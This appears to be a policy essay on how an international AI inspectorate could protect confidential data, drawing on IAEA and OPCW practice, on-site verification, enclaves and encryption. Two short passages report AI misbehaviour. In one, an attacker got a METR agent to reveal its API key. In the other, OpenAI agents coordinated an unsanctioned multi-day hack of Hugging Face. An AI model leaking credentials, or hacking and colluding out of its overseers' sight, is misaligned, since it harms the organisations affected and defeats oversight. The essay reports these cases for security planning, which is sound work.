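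The closest existing arrangement to an AI inspectorate is voluntary. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that it had started giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that six METR evaluators had moved into the company's offices and that Anthropic could not veto their findings. They use company equipment and internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026), but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information. If the evaluators do most of their work on company equipment, much of the data stays in Anthropic's custody.

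Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information is kept secret because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company therefore shows this information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they examine. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

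METR's earlier terms were stricter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

METR then saw much more when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It received a private version of the company's risk report and extensive other internal data, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its right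 to redact, and say whether its findings depended on the missing parts.

On November 27, Liam Byrne, the chair of the British Parliament's business and science committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. A week later, the company's head of UK and Ireland replied that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to verify (White 2026). The draft treaty would give a company much less freedom to refuse such a request, at least if it came from the United States or China.

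Anthropic chose these evaluators itself. Treaty inspectors would be less welcome because some would represent rival governments. The draft treaty provides for auditors from the United States and China inside organizations that used to do AI research. These auditors would need access similar to METR's, and a company that already hides training details from competitors would have much stronger reasons to hide them from a foreign state.

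METR also holds confidential data on its own systems. In an August 2026 security update, METR (2026) sorted its data into four categories. The most sensitive covers the design of models, training processes, release dates and companies' internal incidents. The next most sensitive covers outputs from unreleased models and the credentials for accessing those models. An AI inspectorate would probably hold both kinds.

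Even careful staff can reveal such things by accident. In a description of its confidentiality rules, METR (2026) warns against putting sensitive information in the titles of calendar events, because screens outside meeting rooms display the titles. It also advises employees not to confirm that they lack access to a particular model. If an evaluator denies having access to four companies' new models and then declines to comment on a fifth, the listener can guess that the evaluator has access to the fifth.

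### Attackers with AI agents

Hackers are already using AI to look for METR's data. The first of METR's two notable incidents in 2026 began in March, when a researcher without access to sensitive data ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. The server held an API key, a credential that lets software use a company's models. The researcher had built the control page with AI-written code, and a flaw in that code silently turned off the login.

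METR suspects that the attacker found the page by searching lists of newly registered websites. The attacker then asked one of the agents to reveal its key, and used the key over three weeks to consume about $600,000 worth of computing on public models. METR overlooked the increase partly because its normal work also uses huge amounts of computing, and partly because the AI company had provided the credits for free, so there was no bill.

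The second incident, in May, was more relevant to an inspectorate because the attackers tried to reach internal data. They seemed to want money and may have been seeking access to frontier models. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems, tried stolen passwords and sent phishing emails to staff. At the same time, METR's public website for reading test transcripts had a bug that could have let visitors query a database of unpublished data. The database wasn't supposed to contain anything sensitive, but somebody had accidentally included outputs from restricted models.

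An independent researcher found the bug and reported it. The attackers had briefly tried the same part of the website, but METR saw no sign that they found the flaw, and it believes that nobody accessed sensitive data in either incident. This assurance also comes from the victim, but METR explained much more about how the flaws worked than the IAEA did after 2012.

An attacker who fails to reach an inspectorate's confidential files could still do harm by breaking into its ordinary business systems. An inspected party could work out the date and place of the next visit from the travel bookings stored there, and a foreign intelligence service could search the salary records for inspectors who might need money.

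AI agents can even break into systems without a hacker directing them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

Automated searches for weaknesses, like the one against METR in May, probably leave defenders less time to repair a flaw before somebody finds it. An intruder who stole an inspectorate's file of unrepaired weaknesses in data centers would not need to search for them.

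Security flaws in the inspectorate's own monitoring devices could be especially slow to fix. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the devices that intercept data between chips, so that neither can hide a back door in them. A security update could also contain a back door, so both sides would presumably have to vet each update before installing it. If vetting takes two months, a hacker who discovers the flaw on the first day can exploit it throughout that time.

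## Processing and keeping data at the inspected site

If an inspectorate never collects a file, nobody can steal it from the inspectorate's headquarters, find it on a retired server or pass it to a friendly government. With on-site processing, the inspectorate analyzes data inside the inspected facility and takes away only a result. For an AI inspectorate, this would matter most for model weights, training code and training data, which inspectors may need to check but have little need to keep.

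On-site processing only avoids creating more copies of the data elsewhere. A disloyal employee or a hacker might still steal it from the facility, as they could have before any inspectors came.

### Nuclear drawings and chemical samples

Paragraph 8 of the IAEA's INFCIRC/153 lets a state keep especially sensitive designs on its own premises, but the state must store them where inspectors can easily look at them again.

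The NRC's *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* explains how an American company can get this treatment. When it submits the information, the company must identify the document or the sensitive part of it and give its full reasons. If the NRC agrees, it chooses a place where the document will stay available to the IAEA. A request to withhold a document from the American public does not count as a request for this treatment.

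Keeping a drawing at the inspected site keeps it out of the agency's files, but the inspector still sees it and may remember it. The OPCW goes further by limiting what its inspectors see.

The OPCW's main instrument for on-site analysis separates a mixture into its chemicals and records a characteristic pattern for each. The full output could show a competitor which solvents and additives a plant uses. The OPCW therefore runs the data through a program called AMDIS, which compares each pattern with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), an American government bulletin for chemical companies, calls this "blinding" software. The program counts a chemical as identified if the match is better than 80 percent and displays only the chemicals the inspectors are looking for. The instrument shows whether a chemical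 is present, but not how much of it there is.

Where possible, a plant employee takes the sample while the inspectors and American officials watch. The inspectors divide it into eight portions. They use two for on-site analysis and reserve four for outside laboratories. The American officials keep one, and the last stays in joint custody so that neither side can swap it before a later test. The plant can ask for any unused material back.

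If the result is unclear, the convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyze the sample. American law forbids sending samples taken in the United States to a laboratory abroad, and in 2006 the country had exactly two designated laboratories. American laboratories would therefore have done all the analysis of a sample from an American plant, and other countries would have had to accept their results.

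The OPCW has used on-site analysis regularly. By July 2014 it had carried out 68 sampling missions at plants handling one category of controlled chemicals, according to Forman and Gregg (2014), in *Chemical Analysis in Verification*. But the restricted mode can prevent chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample, according to *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, a poster from the OPCW's laboratory. The library of about 5,000 chemicals may also lack the one a plant is secretly making. Investigators of an alleged chemical attack can look for chemicals outside the library, so the OPCW accepts the restriction for routine visits but not when it already suspects a serious violation.

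AMDIS does not control what happens to the raw data. A diagram in the American bulletin shows that the instrument saves its data to a computer before AMDIS filters it. Anyone who took that computer home could run different software on the same file, so the company also needs to know who has custody of the disk.

### How an AI check could work

Nobody has built an equivalent for AI data centers. Baker and colleagues propose most of the parts, and the rest is standard cryptography. A check of one training run might go like this:

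1. During training, the operator logs the code, data and settings, and regularly saves a snapshot of the unfinished model.
2. The operator hashes the logs and snapshots and sends the inspectorate only the hashes. From then on, it cannot change the files without the inspectorate noticing.
3. After the hashes have arrived, the inspectorate picks some stretches of the training run at random.
4. The operator copies the files for those stretches to a machine in the facility that both sides have checked. The machine confirms that the files match the hashes, repeats the training from one snapshot to the next, and compares its result with the snapshot the operator saved.
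5. The machine reports whether they match. Both sides sign a short record with the hashes, the stretches tested, the software version and the verdict, and this record travels to headquarters in encrypted form.

The operator has to send the hashes before it learns which stretches will be sampled. Otherwise it could prepare genuine files for those stretches and invent the rest.

Suppose an operator saves 1,000 snapshots during a run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. The inspectorate tests 30 of the stretches between them, which requires 3 × 10^22 operations. A machine with 100 H100 chips running at half their top speed could do this in about seven days. If the operator had falsified a tenth of the stretches, the chance of catching at least one would be about 96 percent.

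If each of the 1,000 snapshots takes up 2 terabytes, the total is 2,000 terabytes. At the price Baker and colleagues give for solid-state drives, $90 for 2 terabytes, the drives would cost $90,000. Renting the chips for the whole run at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.1 million. A full snapshot also contains working data that can be several times larger than the weights. The operator could reuse the drives or save fewer snapshots, but with fewer snapshots, each stretch between them would take longer to repeat.

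A match shows that the logged code and data produce the saved model. The operator could still have trained other models on other chips, so the inspectorate would also need to account for the rest of the data center's computing.

Repeating a computation exactly is also hard because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thousands of processors may add numbers in a slightly different order each time, and even a tiny difference in the result completely changes a file's hash. The inspectorate could accept small differences, but a dishonest operator might exploit the margin.

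Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to exactly repeating a finished model's computations, and think fairly simple methods can remove each of them. One method is to use whole numbers, which need much less rounding. Training can also be repeated exactly, since Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure. However, making training exactly repeatable may slow it down on common AI chips.

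Records of how people use a model can include medical data or state secrets. Storing them adds only about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing them, but the stored copy could leak. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting it after a few days if nothing looks wrong, or letting large customers keep their own logs and submit them on request. The operator could also send hashes of all the records and store only the few that the inspectorate selects. But if the inspectorate selects them while the model is running, the operator might behave honestly only for those.

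### Hash trees

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the machine check part of a 2-terabyte model without reading the whole file. If the operator hashed the model as a single file, the machine would have to read all of it to check any part.

For a file with eight blocks, the operator hashes each block, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four new hashes. Repeating this gives two hashes and finally one, the root, which the operator sends to the inspectorate. To prove later that block 3 belongs to the file, the operator supplies the block and three hashes: the one for block 4, the one covering blocks 1 and 2, and the one covering blocks 5 to 8. The checker hashes block 3, combines the result with the three hashes in turn, and should get the root.

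Each doubling of the file adds only one hash to the proof. A 2-terabyte model in 1-megabyte blocks has about 2 million blocks, or about 2^21, so a proof for one block takes 21 hashes of 32 bytes, or 672 bytes. The whole tree is about 128 megabytes and stays with the operator, while the inspectorate needs only the 32-byte root.

The inspectorate could then check, for example, that two data centers are running the same model by testing 300 random blocks at each. The proofs for 300 blocks total about 200 kilobytes. Sampling is good at finding large discrepancies but almost useless for small ones. If 1 percent of the blocks differed, the test would find at least one of them with a probability of about 95 percent, but if only 20 blocks differed, the probability would be 0.3 percent.

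The two sides also need a fair way to choose the blocks, because the operator may suspect that the inspectorate will pick the most revealing parts. They can hold a joint lottery. The operator secretly picks a number between 1 and 2 million and sends the inspectorate a hash that commits to it. The inspectorate announces its own number, and the operator then reveals the one it picked. They add the two numbers, subtracting 2 million if the sum exceeds 2 million. If the numbers are 1,400,000 and 900,000, they test block 300,000. Neither side can steer the result, but an operator who dislikes it might refuse to reveal its number. The rules should therefore treat a refusal as a failed check.

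### Guessable facts and revealing answers

A hash hides a model well because nobody can guess 2 terabytes of weights, but a spy could find a hashed chip count by hashing every plausible number until one matches.

The operator therefore adds a random 32-byte value to the number before hashing it. To open the commitment, the operator reveals both. It cannot later claim a different number, because finding a random value that gives the same hash with another number is practically impossible. The operator has to store the random value safely, because it cannot prove what it declared without it.

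In a hash tree, every guessable entry needs its own random value, because the proof for one entry includes the hash of its neighbor. If an inspector asks to see line 7 of a log and line 8 contains only a chip count with no random value, the inspector could work out line 8 by hashing possible counts until one matches the hash in the proof for line 7.

Several verdicts together can also reveal more than any one of them. Suppose the machine may answer whether a site has more than a given number of chips. An inspectorate that asks about 50,000, then 25,000 or 75,000 depending on the answer, and so on, can determine any count up to 100,000 exactly with 17 questions. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often the inspectorate may ask them.

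A dishonest programmer could also hide stolen data in the signed record. Some signature methods use a fresh random number for each signature, and the programmer could replace it with a piece of a secret file. The operator should require a method that allows only one valid signature for each message, and a record with fixed fields and no free text.

### Three ways to trust the machine

The operator fears that the machine on site will copy secrets, and the inspectorate fears that the operator has altered it to approve everything.

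One solution is for both sides to inspect the hardware. They could order ten identical machines, pick one at random to use, and take the other nine apart. If an operator had tampered with a single machine, it would have only a one-in-ten chance of being picked. Tampering with all ten would work only if the examiners could not recognize the change, which is quite possible because an H100 chip has 80 billion transistors. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its published design as an open research problem.

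After the inspection, the machine must stay in a locked room with both sides' seals and cameras so that neither side is ever alone with it. Nuclear inspectors already do something similar on a smaller scale. According to Baker and colleagues, they read the logs of monitoring devices on site while the owner supervises, and the owner could be allowed to examine a random sample of the devices for hidden functions. Harack and colleagues propose a data center checked by both sides, which would apply the idea to whole computations. They also consider putting it on neutral ground, which would stop the host's police from seizing it but would require the operator's data to leave the site.

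The second solution is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work with it. An enclave is meant to protect the data during that work. It can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that it ran a particular program. The operator would know that the program reports only a verdict, and the inspectorate would know that the operator had not replaced the program.

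Enclaves are attractive because they are already on the market and slow computation only slightly. Nvidia builds one into its H100 chip. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to check how AI chips are used, concludes that enclaves on AI chips still need research and development before regulators or treaty inspectors could depend on them.

The third solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a computation gave a certain result, which anyone can check without seeing the inputs. The operator can use any machine, because a false result would fail the check. This would be the best answer to mutual distrust if it took less computing. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes such proofs as "prohibitive" and enclaves as the more efficient alternative. For example, if producing a proof took 10,000 times as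 much computing as the original work, the seven-day check above would take about 190 years.

Zero-knowledge proofs are more practical for small claims. An operator could prove that the chip counts it has committed to for 40 buildings add up to less than a treaty limit, without revealing any individual count. An inspectorate might use proofs for sums like this and a jointly guarded machine for repeating training runs.

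### Cheap physical attacks on enclaves

In the fall of 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat enclaves using inexpensive equipment and physical access to the server. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on machines with an older type of memory. *TEE.fail*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, works on current servers and affects enclaves from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reported that attackers could also use it to undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips by extracting the keys that sign attestations.

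AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that its product is not meant to resist physical attacks and that the company plans no fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats physical attacks as out of scope. The security specialist Bruce Schneier disagrees, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

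The manufacturers' position is reasonable for most customers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that designers gave up resistance to physical attacks to make enclaves fast, so customers have to trust the cloud company to guard the hardware. A large cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own servers. In a treaty inspection, however, the party under suspicion controls the building and may have the use of a government's laboratories.

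An operator using these attacks against on-site processing would be more interested in the machine's signing keys than in the weights and code, which it already has. With the keys, it could run any program it liked and attest that the inspectorate's program had run and found nothing wrong. It could also read whatever the inspectorate had put on the machine in confidence, such as test questions or alarm thresholds. Harack and colleagues recommend making the machinery's design open and keeping the contents of the tests secret, but a broken enclave would expose those contents.

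If the machine were at the inspectorate's headquarters instead, the inspectorate's staff or the host country's government could use the same attacks to read the operator's weights.

An enclave in the host's building therefore also needs physical protection. According to Schneier's post, the attack in *TEE.fail* takes about three minutes, so a short gap in supervision would be enough. Cameras, seals and a case that erases the keys when opened would make an attack harder to carry out unnoticed. A jointly inspected machine needs much the same precautions. An enclave still adds a barrier, for example against a hacker who gets in over the internet, but it cannot replace joint custody.

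### The camera recordings Iran kept

Iran's arrangement with the IAEA in February 2021 shows what can happen when an inspected state keeps the evidence. Iran was about to stop the additional monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal, because the United States had left the deal and reimposed sanctions. The IAEA (2021) told its Board that it and Iran had reached a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" on February 21, under which the agency would continue necessary monitoring for up to three months.

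The monitoring equipment would keep recording, but the IAEA could not see the data. Press TV (2021) reported that Iran's atomic energy organization said the data would stay only in Iran. Iran would hand over the data if the United States lifted the sanctions within three months, and would otherwise erase it permanently. Murphy (2021), in *IAEA says talks with Iran continue as monitoring deal set to expire*, compared the system to a black box. Diplomats said the system included continuous measurements of how highly Iran was enriching its uranium.

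Both sides gained because the recordings could not leak from Vienna, Iran could use them to bargain, and the IAEA might be able to close the gap later.

The sanctions stayed in place. The two sides extended the understanding by a month and then let it lapse, but as far as is publicly known, Iran did not erase the recordings. The cameras still needed maintenance and new storage media. In a joint statement on September 12, published by the IAEA, Iran allowed inspectors to service the equipment and replace the media. The media would stay in Iran under the seals of both sides.

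Iran carried out the agreement only in part. Inspectors visited the sites from September 20 to 22, but Iran kept them out of a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran does not abide by agreement on monitoring equipment*. In June, apparent sabotage had destroyed one of the four IAEA cameras there, and Iran had not returned that camera's storage medium. Arms Control Association's *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure* (2021) reported that the agency considered the workshop to be covered by the agreement. The IAEA (2021) had already warned its Board that the agency needed continuity of knowledge to resume full monitoring later, and that Iran had to correct the situation without delay.

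Iran let the agency install new cameras at Karaj in December. But in June 2022, after the Board passed a resolution criticizing it, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. The IAEA was never able to see the recordings made since February 2021. It later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, some centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium concentrate, and could not restore that knowledge.

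The joint seals could have shown whether anyone had opened the storage media, but they could not ensure that Iran would hand the media over, and they were no help with the storage medium missing from Karaj. In information security terms, the arrangement protected the data's confidentiality and integrity, but its availability depended on Iran.

Sending Vienna a daily hash of each camera's recordings would have helped only a little. The agency could have checked later that nobody had edited the recordings, but it could not have reconstructed any it never received. An encrypted copy in Vienna would have been more useful, especially if Iran and the agency had split the key so that neither could open it alone. Iran could then have kept the contents secret but not destroyed the copy. It might have refused, though, since the threat to erase the data was part of its leverage.

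The damage also depends on what the cameras were monitoring. Inspectors can often measure declared nuclear material again after a gap, but they have no similar way to count centrifuge parts that a state made during the gap and then moved elsewhere. AI training is more like making centrifuge parts, but much faster. A large cluster could reach the draft treaty's limit within hours, so a camera that failed overnight might miss an entire banned run. The operator could copy the resulting model to a few drives before the inspectors came back.

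### What on-site processing costs

Analysts often understand old data better after learning something new, but an inspectorate that keeps only verdicts has no data of its own to re-examine. If a researcher discovered in 2030 a way to disguise a training run so that it passed the check, an inspectorate with copies of the logs from 2029 could search them for signs of the trick. If it had only a list of passes, it would depend on the operators still having the files, though the hashes would prove that any surviving files were the original ones.

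Paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153 partly solves this by requiring the state to keep its documents available, and the OPCW's jointly held portion of each sample serves a similar purpose. An AI agreement could require operators to keep the tested snapshots under joint seals for a few years. This would conflict with the proposal to delete sensitive records after a few days, so the retention period should probably depend on the type of data, long for training snapshots and short for customers' prompts.

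Accusations would also be harder to prove if the machine released only verdicts. Suppose it reports a mismatch at a Chinese data center. China says that the software is faulty, and the inspectorate has only a signed record containing the word "fail". That record would convince few governments that did not already trust the machine. A zero-knowledge proof would be better evidence because any government could check it, but it can only show that an operator's claim is true. If the operator cannot produce a proof, the operator may have cheated or its computer may have crashed.

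False alarms make such disputes more likely. The OPCW's poster describes false positives as the biggest challenge of chemical analysis because of their political effects. If an AI inspectorate ran 30 checks at each of 40 data centers in every round of inspections, and one check in 1,000 failed by accident at a compliant site, it should expect about one false alarm per round.

Baker and colleagues suggest handling unclear results in stages. The inspectorate would first ask for an explanation and then test the suspicious site more intensively. If the results were still unclear, the machine could release more detail, more of the operator's own employees could review the files, and eventually the inspectors might read the code themselves. In extreme cases the inspectorate could demand that the operator switch off its chips during the investigation. An honest operator would reveal little in most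 years, but it would have to accept in advance that a false alarm could expose some of its secrets.

Governments may not be satisfied with receiving only verdicts, even when nothing goes wrong. The draft treaty would give the United States and China all of the inspectorate's data, whereas on-site processing requires each of them to trust a machine in the other's territory. Harack and colleagues estimate that the parties could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. This suggests that parties to an earlier agreement would have to accept either more disclosure or weaker checks.

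Processing and keeping data at the inspected site depends on the host, which controls the electricity, the doors and the inspectors' visas. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, so that an operator does worse by blocking an inspection than by failing it. The rule works only if the other parties are willing to enforce it. When the IAEA's Board criticized Iran in June 2022, Iran responded by removing cameras.

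## Encrypting data in transit and in storage

Even an inspectorate that does most of its analysis on site has to send some data to headquarters, such as verdicts, alarms and camera images. Encryption can protect this data in transit and in storage, as long as anyone who steals the data doesn't also get the keys.

### One message from a seal

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed a battery-powered seal for containers of nuclear material. Opening the container breaks a loop of optical fiber in the seal, which then sends a message to the inspectorate. Coram, Hymel and colleagues describe how such a message gets to headquarters in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*. The later steps below are based on common practice, because the IAEA does not publish details of its internal systems.

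1. The seal writes a message such as "container 417 opened at 02:14", signs it and encrypts it. A thief who extracted the keys from the device could read its messages and forge new ones. If the seal detects tampering, it therefore destroys its keys and switches to a default key, which warns the inspectorate.
2. The message crosses the operator's network and then the internet. An eavesdropper gets scrambled data, its size and the time of sending. The operator can also block the message, but the inspectorate will notice if the seal is supposed to report every hour.
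3. A server facing the internet receives the message and passes it, still encrypted, to the internal network. There, another computer decrypts it and checks the signature. A thief on the outer server gets only scrambled data and a record of which devices reported when. If the outer server did the decrypting, the thief could read every message that arrived.
4. The database encrypts the message again with a data key, for example one that covers a single facility. It encrypts the data key with a master key and stores the result next to the message. A thief who steals the disks can read nothing. With one data key as well, the thief can read one facility's records, and with the master key, the whole archive.
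5. When an analyst asks for the record, the system checks the analyst's permission, uses the master key to recover the data key, and decrypts the message. A thief who controls the analyst's computer can read whatever the analyst opens, without stealing any key.

Using two levels of keys makes the master key easier to protect. The inspectorate can keep the master key in a tamper-resistant box that decrypts data keys on request but never releases the master key. An intruder who controls the database server could still have the box decrypt data keys one after another, so the box should limit requests. If analysts normally open 20 files a day, the box can refuse the 500th request. The inspectorate can also divide the master key among several people.

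Two levels of keys also make the master key easy to replace. If 10,000 data keys protect a 100-terabyte archive, the inspectorate only has to re-encrypt the data keys, which total about 320 kilobytes. But replacing the master key doesn't protect the data if a thief has already copied the archive and the old master key.

### Why signing and encrypting are separate

Encryption does not necessarily stop someone from changing a message. Suppose a simple cipher adds a secret digit to each digit of a reading and keeps only the last digit of each sum. With the secret digits 5 and 7, a reading of 20 kilograms becomes 77. An operator who doesn't know the secret digits can still change 77 to 67, which headquarters will decrypt as 10 kilograms. Coram and colleagues write that changing an encrypted message produces a malformed result that the inspectorate can easily detect, which is true of some ciphers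 but not of those that allow this kind of change.

Encryption also does not show who sent a message. Anyone with the inspectorate's public key can use it to encrypt a false reading. A signature solves both problems, but anyone along the way can still read a signed message unless the device also encrypts it.

The first version of Sandia's seal saved battery power by using keys that it shared with the inspectorate. But the inspectorate could then have produced any message that the seal could, so a government accused of opening a container could claim that the inspectors had invented the alarm. If the seal instead signs with a private key that never leaves it, other governments can check the message with the public key. Draelos recommends public-key methods when many countries rely on the same data in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*.

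The inspectorate also has to know which public key belongs to which seal. In Sandia's second version, the seal sent its public key over the operator's network when it first connected. An operator who had also obtained the encryption key could have replaced the seal's public key with its own, then altered every later message and signed the altered versions. In the third version, a device controlled by the inspectorate signs the seal's public key before the seal leaves headquarters, so the operator can no longer substitute a key without detection. But anyone who stole the signing device's private key could make fake seals that headquarters would accept.

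A signed message can be genuine but old. An operator could record the signed message "container 417 closed" on Monday and resend it on Tuesday after opening the container. Each message therefore needs a timestamp or sequence number that the signature covers.

Even a fresh signature covers only what the sensor detected. If somebody holds a photograph of an undisturbed storeroom in front of a camera, the camera will sign the resulting image. *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* (Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues) suggests placing cameras so that they film each other, or shining spots of light into the room in an unpredictable pattern and checking that they appear in the picture. Some cameras in highly radioactive rooms are analog and cannot sign at all. In 2013 the IAEA began testing a chip that detects changes in such a camera's wiring, according to *Use of Specialized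 Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data* (2014).

### Letting the host read the messages

A country that lets foreigners install a sealed transmitter on its territory will want to know what the device transmits. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a solution that came out of work on verifying a nuclear test ban. The instrument adds a fixed ending, such as 16 binary zeros, to each reading and encrypts the whole with a secret key. The host and the inspectorate both have a second key that only decrypts. The host can decrypt each message and confirm that it contains nothing extra before letting it out. But the host can't encrypt a false reading, and random data would have only a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something with the right ending. A longer ending would reduce that chance further.

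This does not work with a cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, because a host with the key could forge messages. The inspectorate would have to withhold the key until each message was sent, and the host would have to trust the inspectorate until then.

Simmons then showed that the host could still be deceived. If two different encrypted messages both decrypt to "no explosion", the choice of which one to send gives the instrument's owner one extra bit, and the host sees nothing wrong. In some signature methods, the hidden message can be as long as the visible one.

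According to ScienceBlogs (2018), Simmons discovered the problem in an American plan for letting the Soviet Union count 100 missiles that trucks would shuffle among 1,000 silos. Soviet-built encryption modules were supposed to transmit only whether a silo held a missile, but they could also have revealed which silo it was, since ten hidden bits are enough to number 1,000 silos. The details are uncertain because the account relies on Simmons's recollections 20 years later and a reader disputed the treaty background. The plan was never used, reportedly because of its cost.

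*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a later Sandia paper, has each party add its own authentication to the data, so that nobody could forge a message undetected unless all the parties worked together. In an AI treaty, the United States, China and the inspectorate could each add a signature. However, the paper assumes that the instrument produces accurate data and that no party has to keep any of the data secret from the others.

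An AI inspectorate would probably want to withhold some sensor data from the operator, who could otherwise learn what the sensors miss. Coram and colleagues propose a compromise in which the device changes its encryption key periodically, and the inspectorate gives the operator the old key after checking the operator's declarations. The operator can then read the old messages but not the current ones, so it would discover any theft of its data only after the data had been sent.

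A strict limit on message size would reduce that risk. At 1,000 bytes a minute, a device would need about 3,800 years to smuggle out a 2-terabyte model. It could still send a password or a list of training settings in the first message, so the limit protects large files much better than short secrets.

### Cameras and the declarations portal

The IAEA says its newer surveillance cameras combine three layers of cryptographic protection with housings that reveal tampering. A protected core inside each camera holds the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the keys.

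Since May 2017, the IAEA has run the State Declarations Portal for documents from governments. Murray, Mock and colleagues, in *How the State Declarations Portal Provides A Secure Communication Channel*, explain that officials log in with a PIN and a code from a small device that generates a new one every 60 seconds. They must sign each file with their own private key and encrypt it with the IAEA's public key before uploading it, and the portal rejects unencrypted files. The IAEA decrypts the files only inside the safeguards department's internal network. It sends replies the same way, encrypted for particular officials.

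This design limits what a hacker could get from the portal's public website. Even a hacker who tricked an official into typing a PIN and code on a fake page, and used them within the minute, could not open the official's files without the private key. Before the portal existed, Nilsen (1997), in *Information Security Implementations for Remote Monitoring*, proposed encrypting data before it reached the web server because newspapers kept reporting flaws in web software. Every user would have needed extra software and keys. Nilsen's team also built prototypes of a one-way optical link, with only a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other. An inspectorate could use such a link to bring data into its internal network without giving an intruder a way to send it out, although the receiving computer could not send a request for a new copy of a damaged file.

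The portal protects only what governments send through it. By mid-2021, officials from 94 states were using it and had made 3,551 submissions in about four years. In 2020 alone, the IAEA received 23,682 official communications of all kinds. Most therefore arrived by other routes, such as email, letters and USB sticks, which may have had much weaker protection.

### The intrusion into the chemical security database

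In January 2024, hackers attacked the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a database much like one an inspectorate would keep. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran it for plants that hold dangerous chemicals. Plants used it to report which chemicals they had and how they stored them, assess their own weaknesses, and describe their alarms, barriers and other defenses. Terrorists or saboteurs could use this information to choose a plant and plan an attack.

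The intruder got into an Ivanti Connect Secure appliance, a device that handles remote connections, installed a webshell, a small program for giving commands through a web page, and used it several times over two days. On January 26, CISA noticed suspicious activity and took the system offline. In a letter to the plants on June 20, CISA (2024) said it had found no access beyond the Ivanti device and no sign that data had been taken. All the information was encrypted with AES-256, a standard cipher with a 256-bit key, and the keys were "hidden from the type of access the threat actor had".

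CISA still had to tell the plants that someone might have seen their security plans. The data at risk went back to June 2007. The plants had also submitted employees and visitors for checks against a terrorist watchlist, and the data included their personal details, such as dates of birth and, for some foreigners, passport numbers. SC Media reported that more than 100,000 people might be affected. According to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*, that was enough to make the intrusion a "major incident" under federal law, even without evidence of theft.

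CISA had never collected these people's addresses, which made the database less revealing but meant that CISA couldn't contact them itself. It asked the plants to notify them or supply their contact details, but required neither. It also advised account holders to change any password they had used elsewhere, although it had found no evidence of stolen credentials.

The encryption may well have prevented a serious loss, but the public evidence doesn't show that it did. It was tested only if the intruder got past the Ivanti device. In that case, the result would have depended on where the keys were, which is unclear from CISA's wording. A database has to decrypt a security plan to show it to an authorized user, so an intruder who controlled the application might have read the plan without finding a key. SC Media reported that the intruder evaded the manufacturer's integrity checker, so investigators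 may not have been able to see everything the intruder did.

If an inspectorate could prove that its encryption keys were in a separate device and that the device had received no unusual requests, it could tell the inspected parties which files an intruder might have opened. It should also delete old security plans, since a file from 2007 may describe fences and storage tanks that are still in place.

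### Traffic recorded now

A spy can record encrypted traffic today and wait for a way to read it. If the IAEA kept the same key pair for its portal for ten years, someone who recorded the uploads and then stole the private key could decrypt ten years of declarations.

The fourth version of Sandia's seal protects old recordings of sensor data even if a thief later extracts the seal's permanent private key. The seal and headquarters create temporary key pairs, use them to agree on an encryption key, and then delete them. But the recordings still contain the temporary public keys, so someone who finds a way to calculate private keys from public ones can decrypt all the recordings.

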